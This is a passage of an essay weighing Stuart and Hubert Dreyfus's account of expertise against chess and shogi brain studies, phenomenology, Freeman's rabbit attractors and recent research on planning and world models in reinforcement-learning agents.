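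Other tests do less to separate the theories. In *Intuition in chess* (2023), Chassy, Lahaye and colleagues asked 63 players, some of them world-class, to evaluate positions after a brief look, but they note that the Dreyfus theory and Gobet's both predict a holistic understanding. In *Quick concurrent responses to global and local cognitive information underlie intuitive understanding*, researchers recorded the brain waves of shogi (Japanese chess) players and found that experts process the whole position and its local details quickly and simultaneously. The players were memorizing positions, so Dreyfus's complaint about rebuilding positions also applies to this study.

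### Activity in the cortex and the caudate

In 2001 Ognjen Amidzic and colleagues published magnetic recordings of brain activity in ten grandmasters and ten amateurs playing against a computer. In the five seconds after each of the computer's moves, the amateurs had more bursts of fast activity in the medial temporal lobe, which helps to form new memories, while the grandmasters had more in the frontal and parietal cortex. The researchers concluded that the grandmasters were retrieving chunks. Dreyfus objected in 2004 that the data in no way supported this. He was right, because a recording of where the brain is active does not show what it is doing there. Amidzic, Riehle and Elbert kept the interpretation in *Toward a Psychophysiology of Expertise* (2006), whose subtitle includes the phrase "a signature of memory chunks" to describe the bursts.

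Dreyfus took the study as confirmation that amateurs and experts use different parts of the brain. That is a fair reading, but the finding conflicts with his later views. By 2010 he thought skill depended mainly on regions below the cortex and conscious reasoning largely on the cortex, yet the grandmasters' extra activity was in the cortex. Magnetic recordings pick up deep structures poorly, so the conflict isn't decisive.

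In 2014 Dreyfus cited a study that suited his account better, a 2012 report by Xiaohong Wan and colleagues on beginners who spent 15 weeks learning a simplified form of shogi. *The Neural System of Postdecision Evaluation in Rostral Frontal Cortex* (Wan, Cheng and Tanaka, 2016) describes the method. Nineteen novices practiced for about 40 minutes a day on a five-by-five board instead of the usual nine-by-nine. Near the beginning and at the end of the training, they lay in a scanner and looked at checkmate problems for two seconds each, then had three seconds to pick the next move from four options. Activity in the head of the caudate nucleus, part of the basal ganglia, grew as they improved and was greater in those who did better. Areas of the cortex were active from the start, and their activity did not change.

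Dreyfus would expect this if the basal ganglia learn which actions work. But the neuroscientist Christof Koch warns in Scientific American's *Intuition May Reveal Where Expertise Resides in the Brain* that the correlation does not show that the caudate causes the good moves. He puts the novices' total practice at 37 to 107 hours, far too little for mastery. Keiji Tanaka, who led the research, told Medical Xpress in *Game of Japanese chess reveals how experts develop their capacity* (2013) that his group still wanted to learn "what computations the caudate nucleus conducts" in finding a move. The caudate could show the same increase in activity if it were retrieving a stored move for each pattern the player recognized.

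Tanaka's earlier work with professional players fits that possibility well. According to RIKEN, the Japanese institute where he worked, an area of the parietal cortex called the precuneus was active when professionals recognized realistic positions, and the caudate was active when they quickly generated a move. Activity in the two areas was strongly correlated during move generation. The players could have been recognizing a pattern and recalling the move associated with it, as Chase and Simon proposed. But Koch also reports that the caudate was not active when players had up to eight seconds to search deliberately. This favors Dreyfus, because it suggests that a quick move is more than a fast version of the same search.

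Players may also keep thinking after a quick move. Wan and colleagues found that areas at the front of experts' brains became active only after the experts had chosen, although nobody had told them whether they were right. This activity tended to be greater when the experts were less sure of their choice.

### "When things are proceeding normally"

In *The Future of Expertise*, Gobet (2018) accused the Dreyfus brothers of ignoring a large body of evidence that experts search. That evidence began with the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, who in 1946 published what strong players said when he asked them to think aloud while choosing a move. Gobet wrote that in the brothers' theory experts neither search nor think analytically, which he called "at variance with empirical data and indeed common sense".

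Dreyfus and Rousse (2018), in *Commentary on Fernand Gobet's (2018) "The Future of Expertise"*, called this a caricature. They pointed to a section of *Mind over Machine* on deliberative rationality, the Dreyfus brothers' term for an expert's reflection on his own intuitions. A master who senses an opportunity he can't yet see may work through a sequence of moves and then judge the resulting position intuitively. Dreyfus and Rousse also quoted the book's summary, "When things are proceeding normally, experts don't solve problems and don't make decisions", and said Gobet had missed the importance of its first clause.

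Dreyfus discussed de Groot in 1982, when he argued that chess is a special case. A player can judge an imagined position as well as the one in front of him, because nothing about it is hidden or vague. A manager imagining next year's market doesn't have that advantage. Dreyfus added that strong masters' calculations can't be crucial, because they still play at expert level with ten seconds a move.

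Gobet was not satisfied, and in *Reply to Dreyfus and Rousse (2018)* he quoted the same book as saying that an expert's deliberation "does not require calculative problem solving", and that conscious calculation reduces an expert to competence at best. The brothers seemed to say both that experts calculate in abnormal situations and that they don't. As for normal situations, one of de Groot's positions was ordinary enough to remind several players of openings or positions they knew, but they still searched.

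Dreyfus and Rousse refute the charge that the brothers denied all search, but they have no answer to that ordinary position. They could say that de Groot's players had plenty of time and had agreed to think aloud, so the players may have searched more than they needed to. Gary Klein and colleagues found in 1995 that the first move a player thinks of is usually good enough. But this defense would replace Dreyfus's 2004 statement that "normally an expert does not calculate" with the narrower claim that calculation adds little. The narrower claim is more plausible and easier to test. An experimenter could ask masters for a move at once and again after five minutes, and count how often the second was better. The original claim is hard to test unless someone can identify a normal situation without first checking whether the expert calculated.

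Allowing search also creates a problem for the model-free theory, because it means that a master's skill in slow chess is not totally model-free. A player who looks ahead uses the rules of chess to work out the position each move would produce. Those rules are part of a model, though they don't determine which reply his opponent will choose. His feel for whether the resulting position is good could still come from model-free learning. TD-Gammon similarly combined rules and learned values.

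Some philosophers object even to the idea that the first, intuitive look is thoughtless. Hubert Dreyfus held that experts see what to do without using concepts, attention or memory. *Against a “Mindless” Account of Perceptual Expertise* disputes this with the example of a radiologist. Gymnasts and hurdlers often get subtle pelvic fractures, so a radiologist who knows that the patient is a gymnast is more likely to notice one on the X-ray. The paper also cites a 2014 experiment in which Assaf Harel and colleagues asked people different questions about the same picture, such as one of a cow. Activity in higher visual areas depended on whether people were asked if the object was natural or if the picture was tilted.

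These examples are stronger evidence against Hubert's position than against Stuart's. Stuart's idea of a perspective already implies that a person's goal changes what stands out, and in 2014 he allowed factual knowledge as an input to the intuitive system. A radiologist who has read many gymnasts' X-rays could have learned from the results where to look, but one who looks at the pelvis because she has just read about these fractures is using knowledge she did not get by trial and error.

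### What an expert can tell an interviewer

The evidence in *Against a “Mindless” Account of Perceptual Expertise* also gives Dreyfus some support, because it includes cases in which experts were wrong about what they were doing. In 2008 Merim Bilalić and colleagues gave chess experts a position with a familiar checkmate in five moves and a less common one in three. The experts found the familiar one and said they were still searching for something better, but eye tracking showed that they kept looking at the features that mattered to the solution they already had. Radiologists' descriptions of how they search an X-ray also often differ from how their eyes move.

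In 2010 Dreyfus applied his doubts about experts' explanations to operations research. Some analysts ask experienced people which facts matter, how those facts change after each decision and what counts as a good result. Others ask for the probabilities of events and the value of each outcome. If the experts act from intuition, the computer bases its recommendation on a made-up account. The rules in an expert system have the same flaw. Dreyfus thought this was a serious problem in familiar but unstructured matters, which include most management.

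Dreyfus allowed for models of novel situations, where even experts have to reason and may be able to report reliably how they did it. He included familiar problems in unfamiliar surroundings, such as an international financial crisis, where nobody has enough experience to rely on intuition. He also accepted models of structured situations whose parameters the analyst can observe directly. Someone modeling a warehouse, for example, can get the stock levels, delivery times and costs from its records without asking the manager how she decides when to reorder.

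Dreyfus's warning would hold even if he were wrong about the brain. If expertise consists of many thousands of chunks that people recognize without noticing, a manager still can't list them for an interviewer. An analyst who accepted either theory would do better to study records of what experts did and how it turned out, much as CHREST learned from master games. De Groot's players could at least say which moves they were considering, so interviews could still help an analyst study the deliberate part of a manager's work.

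The exception for novel situations is weaker than it looks. A manager in a financial crisis may describe her reasoning accurately, but she has had no chance to test it. A model built on her description could therefore match her reasoning and still produce bad advice.

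## A rabbit reaching a carrot: phenomenology and whether skill needs representations

Stuart Dreyfus used model-free learning to explain why experts can't tell an interviewer how they choose. His brother Hubert wanted it to support a larger claim, drawn from his reading of the philosophers Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, that people act skillfully without any inner picture of the things they are dealing with. In 2007 Hubert combined Stuart's theory with a neuroscientist's work on rabbits to show how a brain could do this.

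### Hammers, paintings and tennis swings

In *Being and Time* (1927), Heidegger distinguished two ways people encounter things. A carpenter who is hammering well hardly notices the hammer, because her attention is on the job. Heidegger called a thing encountered this way ready-to-hand. If she stops to consider that the hammer weighs a kilogram and is made of wood and steel, it becomes present-at-hand, an object with properties. Neemeh (2021) explains in *Smooth coping* that Heidegger thought theories of human life had treated the detached attitude as the standard case, although people mostly approach things practically.

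In *Phenomenology of Perception* (1945), Merleau-Ponty described how skill changes what people see. He called the loop between a person and her surroundings the "intentional arc." To an experienced driver, for example, a wet off-ramp looks like a place to slow down. If her response goes badly, she learns to see finer differences between off-ramps and to respond to each more precisely.

"Maximal grip" is the body's tendency to bring a situation closer to an optimum. A gallery visitor moves back from a large painting until it looks right, without working out the distance. Hubert Dreyfus finds the same tendency in tennis. An expert feels her arm drawn into position and feels any departure from a good stroke as tension. She can tell she is getting closer without knowing in advance what the finished stroke will be. He compares this to a soap bubble, which becomes a sphere because each bit of film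 responds to the forces on it, though nothing in the bubble represents a sphere.

The bubble shows that a process can reach a definite result without representing it. But a bubble doesn't learn, and it always settles into the same shape. A tennis player's stroke depends on thousands of earlier strokes and on where her opponent is running, so her brain must carry information about what has worked. Hubert needed a brain process that could carry this information without representing the goal, and he thought Walter Freeman, a neuroscientist at Berkeley, had found one.

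### The smell of food

Freeman used grids of electrodes to record activity in rabbits' olfactory bulbs, the first part of the brain to receive signals about smell. When a rabbit sniffed a smell it had learned to recognize, a burst of activity spread across the bulb in a characteristic pattern. The pattern for sawdust changed after the rabbit learned to recognize banana. Freeman concluded that the patterns depend on what a smell means to the animal, given its history, and are not copies of the stimulus. In his model, learning gives the bulb a set of attractors, which are states it tends to settle into, as a ball settles at the bottom of a bowl.

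Hubert applied the model to a hungry rabbit in his 2007 paper *Why Heideggerian AI Failed and How Fixing It Would Require Making It More Heideggerian*. When the rabbit sniffs, its olfactory bulb settles into the attractor state that marks the smell as food. Hubert used Stuart's theory to explain how the rabbit then gets to the carrot. Through experience, the rabbit's brain has learned which movements to make and what reward to expect along the way. A sudden drop in expected reward, perhaps because the rabbit can't get at the carrot, makes the bulb switch to another attractor, which is linked to a different learned action, such as dragging the carrot.

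The attractor plays the role of what Stuart calls a perspective. Hubert cited Stuart's 2004 model-free essay for the account of learning, but noted in a footnote that it discusses neither a controlling attractor nor the use of expected reward to jump to a new one. The complete rabbit example therefore dates from 2007.

The explanation leaves out how the brain chooses the next attractor. A fence in front of the carrot and a hawk overhead would both make a meal less likely, but the rabbit should drag the carrot in the first case and run in the second. A drop in expected reward can signal to the brain that the present attractor is no longer working, but something else, presumably the sight of the fence or the hawk, has to determine which attractor replaces it.

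Hubert also complained in the 2007 paper that ordinary neural networks get their significance from outside. A network's inputs mean nothing to it, and its designer decides which outputs count as correct. This complaint applies only partly to reward learning, because the learner finds out for itself which actions work. But in a computer simulation someone still has to decide what counts as a reward, as Stuart did when he suggested giving a simulated fielder a 1 for reaching the ball.

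A rabbit's hunger makes a carrot rewarding, so no designer has to specify the reward. This depends on the rabbit's body rather than on the algorithm. The body also matters for which situations a learner treats as alike. Hubert Dreyfus observed in 2002 that everything resembles everything else in indefinitely many ways, so a network may group situations that a person would not. He thought people notice the same similarities because of the structure of their brains and bodies and the order in which they encounter things. In the rabbit, Freeman's attractors supply some of these similarities by grouping smells before reward learning begins.

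### System 0 and the ready-to-hand

In 2014, Stuart Dreyfus made his own connection between Heidegger and the brain. Psychologists often distinguish a fast, intuitive System 1 from a slow, effortful System 2. Stuart proposed that System 0, the brain's procedural system, is the causal basis of the ready-to-hand, and that System 1 is the basis of the present-at-hand. He called the idea "open to research". He linked System 1 to the present-at-hand because it uses the memory for facts and events, and he thought using such memories thoughtfully was much like handling a tool with detachment.

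The first half fits his theory well, but the second is hard to accept. Examining a hammer's weight and materials is slow and deliberate, which is how psychologists describe System 2, whereas Stuart himself calls System 1 fast and effortless. Someone who trusts a toothpaste advertisement because the actor wears a white coat is making a typical System 1 association without taking a detached view.

Neemeh doesn't posit a System 0. He classes everyday skill as mainly Type 1, a category of mental processes that run by themselves and don't need working memory. Walking and ordinary driving meet both conditions. Type 1 processes may involve many different brain systems, so Stuart's evidence that skill has its own memory system doesn't rule out Neemeh's classification, and to that extent the two disagree only about labels.

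Neemeh disagrees more substantially with Hubert, who held that reflection disrupts skilled action. Neemeh finds in Heidegger a second form of the ready-to-hand, in which people reason about what they are doing while they do it. An expert skier can think about the slope ahead while her body adjusts to the snow. On this theory, thinking causes trouble when two tasks compete for working memory, which is why a driver who has been chatting usually stops talking when she reaches heavy traffic. Neemeh says that driving while talking would be puzzling on the "Dreyfusian account", but this is a problem only for Hubert, since Stuart uses the same example to show what System 0 can do.

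### Learning without a model and acting without representations

The rabbit story combines Stuart's claim that an animal can learn a skill without a model with Hubert's claim that the skilled animal's brain contains no representations. Hubert's claim doesn't follow from Stuart's.

"Model-free" means only that the learner does not learn to predict the next situation, whatever else its brain may contain. If the carrot rolls behind a log and the wind carries its smell away, a rabbit that keeps heading for it needs some inner trace of it. The rabbit could learn from reward alone to use that trace, and the trace would be a representation.

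Stuart's own research includes something similar, in a 1998 paper with Eiji Mizutani whose title begins *Totally Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. It deals with problems called non-Markovian, where the current observation leaves out something that matters, so the learner has to take earlier observations into account. The paper's learner uses an Elman network, which does this by feeding its previous activity back in alongside each new input. The method was totally model-free, but its network can retain traces of what it no longer observes.

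The critic raises a similar difficulty, because its value when the rabbit sets off concerns a meal that is still to come. Hubert could answer that the value is like the calls of "hotter" or "colder" in a children's game, which guide the player without telling her what she is looking for. This is fair, since a single number doesn't describe a carrot, but it defends only the narrower claim that the rabbit does not represent its goal.

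A network may also become good at predicting reward by learning how its surroundings behave, even if nobody designed it to. Its training would still be model-free, but the trained network would contain a model.

The philosopher Michael Wheeler accepts much of Hubert's view of skill but keeps a limited kind of representation. In his 2005 book *Reconstructing the Cognitive World*, he argued for action-oriented representations, which describe the surroundings in terms of what the agent can do from its own position for its present task. The brain of a rabbit with such a representation would register something closer to "food, reachable by going left" than to a map with a carrot on it.

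Hubert replied in 2007 that Wheeler had misread Heidegger. He argued that when people cope at their best, the situation draws them in and they respond to it directly, without experiencing a gap between themselves and the world that a representation would have to bridge.

Replying to Hubert in *Cognition in Context*, Wheeler (2008) split the problem of acting on what is relevant into acting well within a context and moving to a new one. He thought representations might have a role within a context, but argued that moving between contexts requires parts of a system to influence one another so continuously that an explanation in terms of representations fails. In the rabbit's case, approaching the carrot is acting within a context, and switching between attractors is moving to a new one. Wheeler could therefore allow representations during the approach, where Stuart's learning operates, and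 agree with Hubert about the switch.

Hubert's reply describes experience convincingly, but a rabbit or a tennis player could have an action-oriented representation without being aware of it. Hubert's 2002 paper also ruled out "semantically interpretable brain representations", and introspection can't show that there are none. He relied on Freeman's model and neural networks for that claim, so what researchers find inside networks trained by reward is directly relevant to it.

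### A network that learned to plan

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked inside a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on a small grid. The player can't pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network learned from 250 million moves by a version of actor-critic learning, the family of methods that Stuart adopted. It had no built-in component for predicting what a move would do, but it ran three rounds of internal computation before each move.

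The researchers trained simple classifiers on the network's activity at each square of the grid. One predicted whether the player would later step onto that square, and from which side. Another predicted whether the player would later push a box off it, and in which direction. Both did far better than classifiers given only the board, and together their predictions usually formed connected routes from the boxes to the targets. When the researchers made the player wait five turns before moving, the decoded routes matched its later moves more closely.

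To find out whether the network used these routes, the researchers built 200 levels in which the player could take a short path or a long one and normally took the short one. They then added the activity pattern for "never step here" to squares on the short path. At the start of the long path, they added the pattern for setting off in the right direction. The player solved the level by the long path in 90 to 99 percent of cases, depending on which layer they altered. In another 200 levels they tried to change a box's route and succeeded in 56 to 81 percent of cases. Random changes of similar size succeeded in 28 to 34 percent of cases for the player's path and 4 to 32 percent for the box's.

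This is good evidence that the network stores a route and acts on it. The evidence that it compares routes and rejects bad ones is weaker, because it comes mainly from examples in which a decoded route improved. Bush and colleagues also count an agent as planning if it predicts the consequences of its actions, with or without an explicit model. But Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found something closer to a model in a Sokoban network trained without one. Some of its connections encode how each possible move changes a position, which the researchers describe as "part of a learned transition model".

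These networks show that model-free learning can produce representations, and even parts of a model, but not that it usually does. Sokoban players do badly if they don't look ahead, and human players also stop and think. A rabbit crossing a field can correct most of its mistakes on the next hop, so it has less need to plan. Bush and colleagues leave open whether an ordinary network would learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

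### How much of the world a skill contains

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a theorem that covers a whole class of agents. They addressed the roboticist Rodney Brooks's claim that "the world is its own best model", which Hubert Dreyfus had echoed when he wrote that the best representation of the world is "the world itself". They use "world model" to mean an estimate of the probability that a given action in one state leads to another state.

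They assume a world with finitely many states and fixed rules, in which the agent can get from any state to any other and always sees exactly where it is. The agent must accept many different goals, including sequences of up to n steps. For each goal, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. Anyone who can observe which action such an agent chooses for each goal can then work out P with an error of at most

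√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

If P is 0.5, n is 101 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07.

In the proof, an experimenter offers an ideal agent choices between goals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tug frees a carrot seven times in ten. The experimenter asks the agent to aim for either more than six successes in ten tugs or six or fewer. It chooses more than six, which has a 65 percent chance. When she raises the dividing line to seven, it chooses seven or fewer, which has a 62 percent chance. She can infer from this switch that a tug works about seven times in ten. An agent that consistently makes such choices well must have information about how tugging works, however it learned.

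In an experiment with a random world of 20 states and five possible actions, the error in the recovered model shrank as agents mastered longer goals. This happened even though every agent failed completely at some goals.

Few animals could meet the theorem's conditions. A rabbit may be excellent at reaching carrots but unable to pursue an arbitrary sequence of goals. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action need not have learned a model. That exception doesn't cover the rabbit, which has to take many steps to reach a carrot.

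Cifuentes (2026) extended the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and can't see everything around them, in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*. This makes it more relevant to animals. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed the theorem's limits in *World Models in Pieces*, proving that if goals can be long enough, an agent that falls short of the optimum will do badly at some of them. They therefore recover the model piece by piece, for the parts of the world that an agent handles well, and note that an agent can often succeed while being completely wrong about parts that don't matter to its task.

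A defender of the Dreyfus brothers can also cite *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, by Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026). They asked how much an agent's behavior reveals about its world if the agent perfectly pursues a single reward. They proved that it reveals n log m bits to an observer who initially knows nothing about the world's rules, where n is now the number of states and m the number of actions. For a world with 20 states and five actions, this is about 46 bits, just enough to list the best action in each state, whereas a full model would need 1,900 probabilities. Similarly, an expert in Stuart's theory has learned a suitable response to each kind of situation.

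The rabbit falls between these cases. It has a few goals, such as eating and escaping, and it may have learned a separate set of responses for each. Richens's theorem would begin to apply if the rabbit could also cross the same field well for purposes it had never practiced.

The defender can also question what researchers mean by a model. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), people have used "world model" for many things, including learned simulators and programs that generate video. In Richens and colleagues' theorem, a world model is information that an outsider can recover from an agent's choices, and they say they have not shown that the agent uses it. Similarly, a forester can learn about past droughts from tree rings, but the tree doesn't use its rings to represent droughts.

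This reply is much weaker against the Sokoban experiment, because changing the stored route changed how the network played. The defender could say that a network is not a brain, and that Freeman's rabbits may work quite differently. She could also say that phenomenologists study how things appear to someone who is acting, and that nobody has shown that anything appears to the network. That would protect Hubert's description of the tennis player, but it would not support his further claim about her brain, which could contain a state like the network's stored route without her noticing it.
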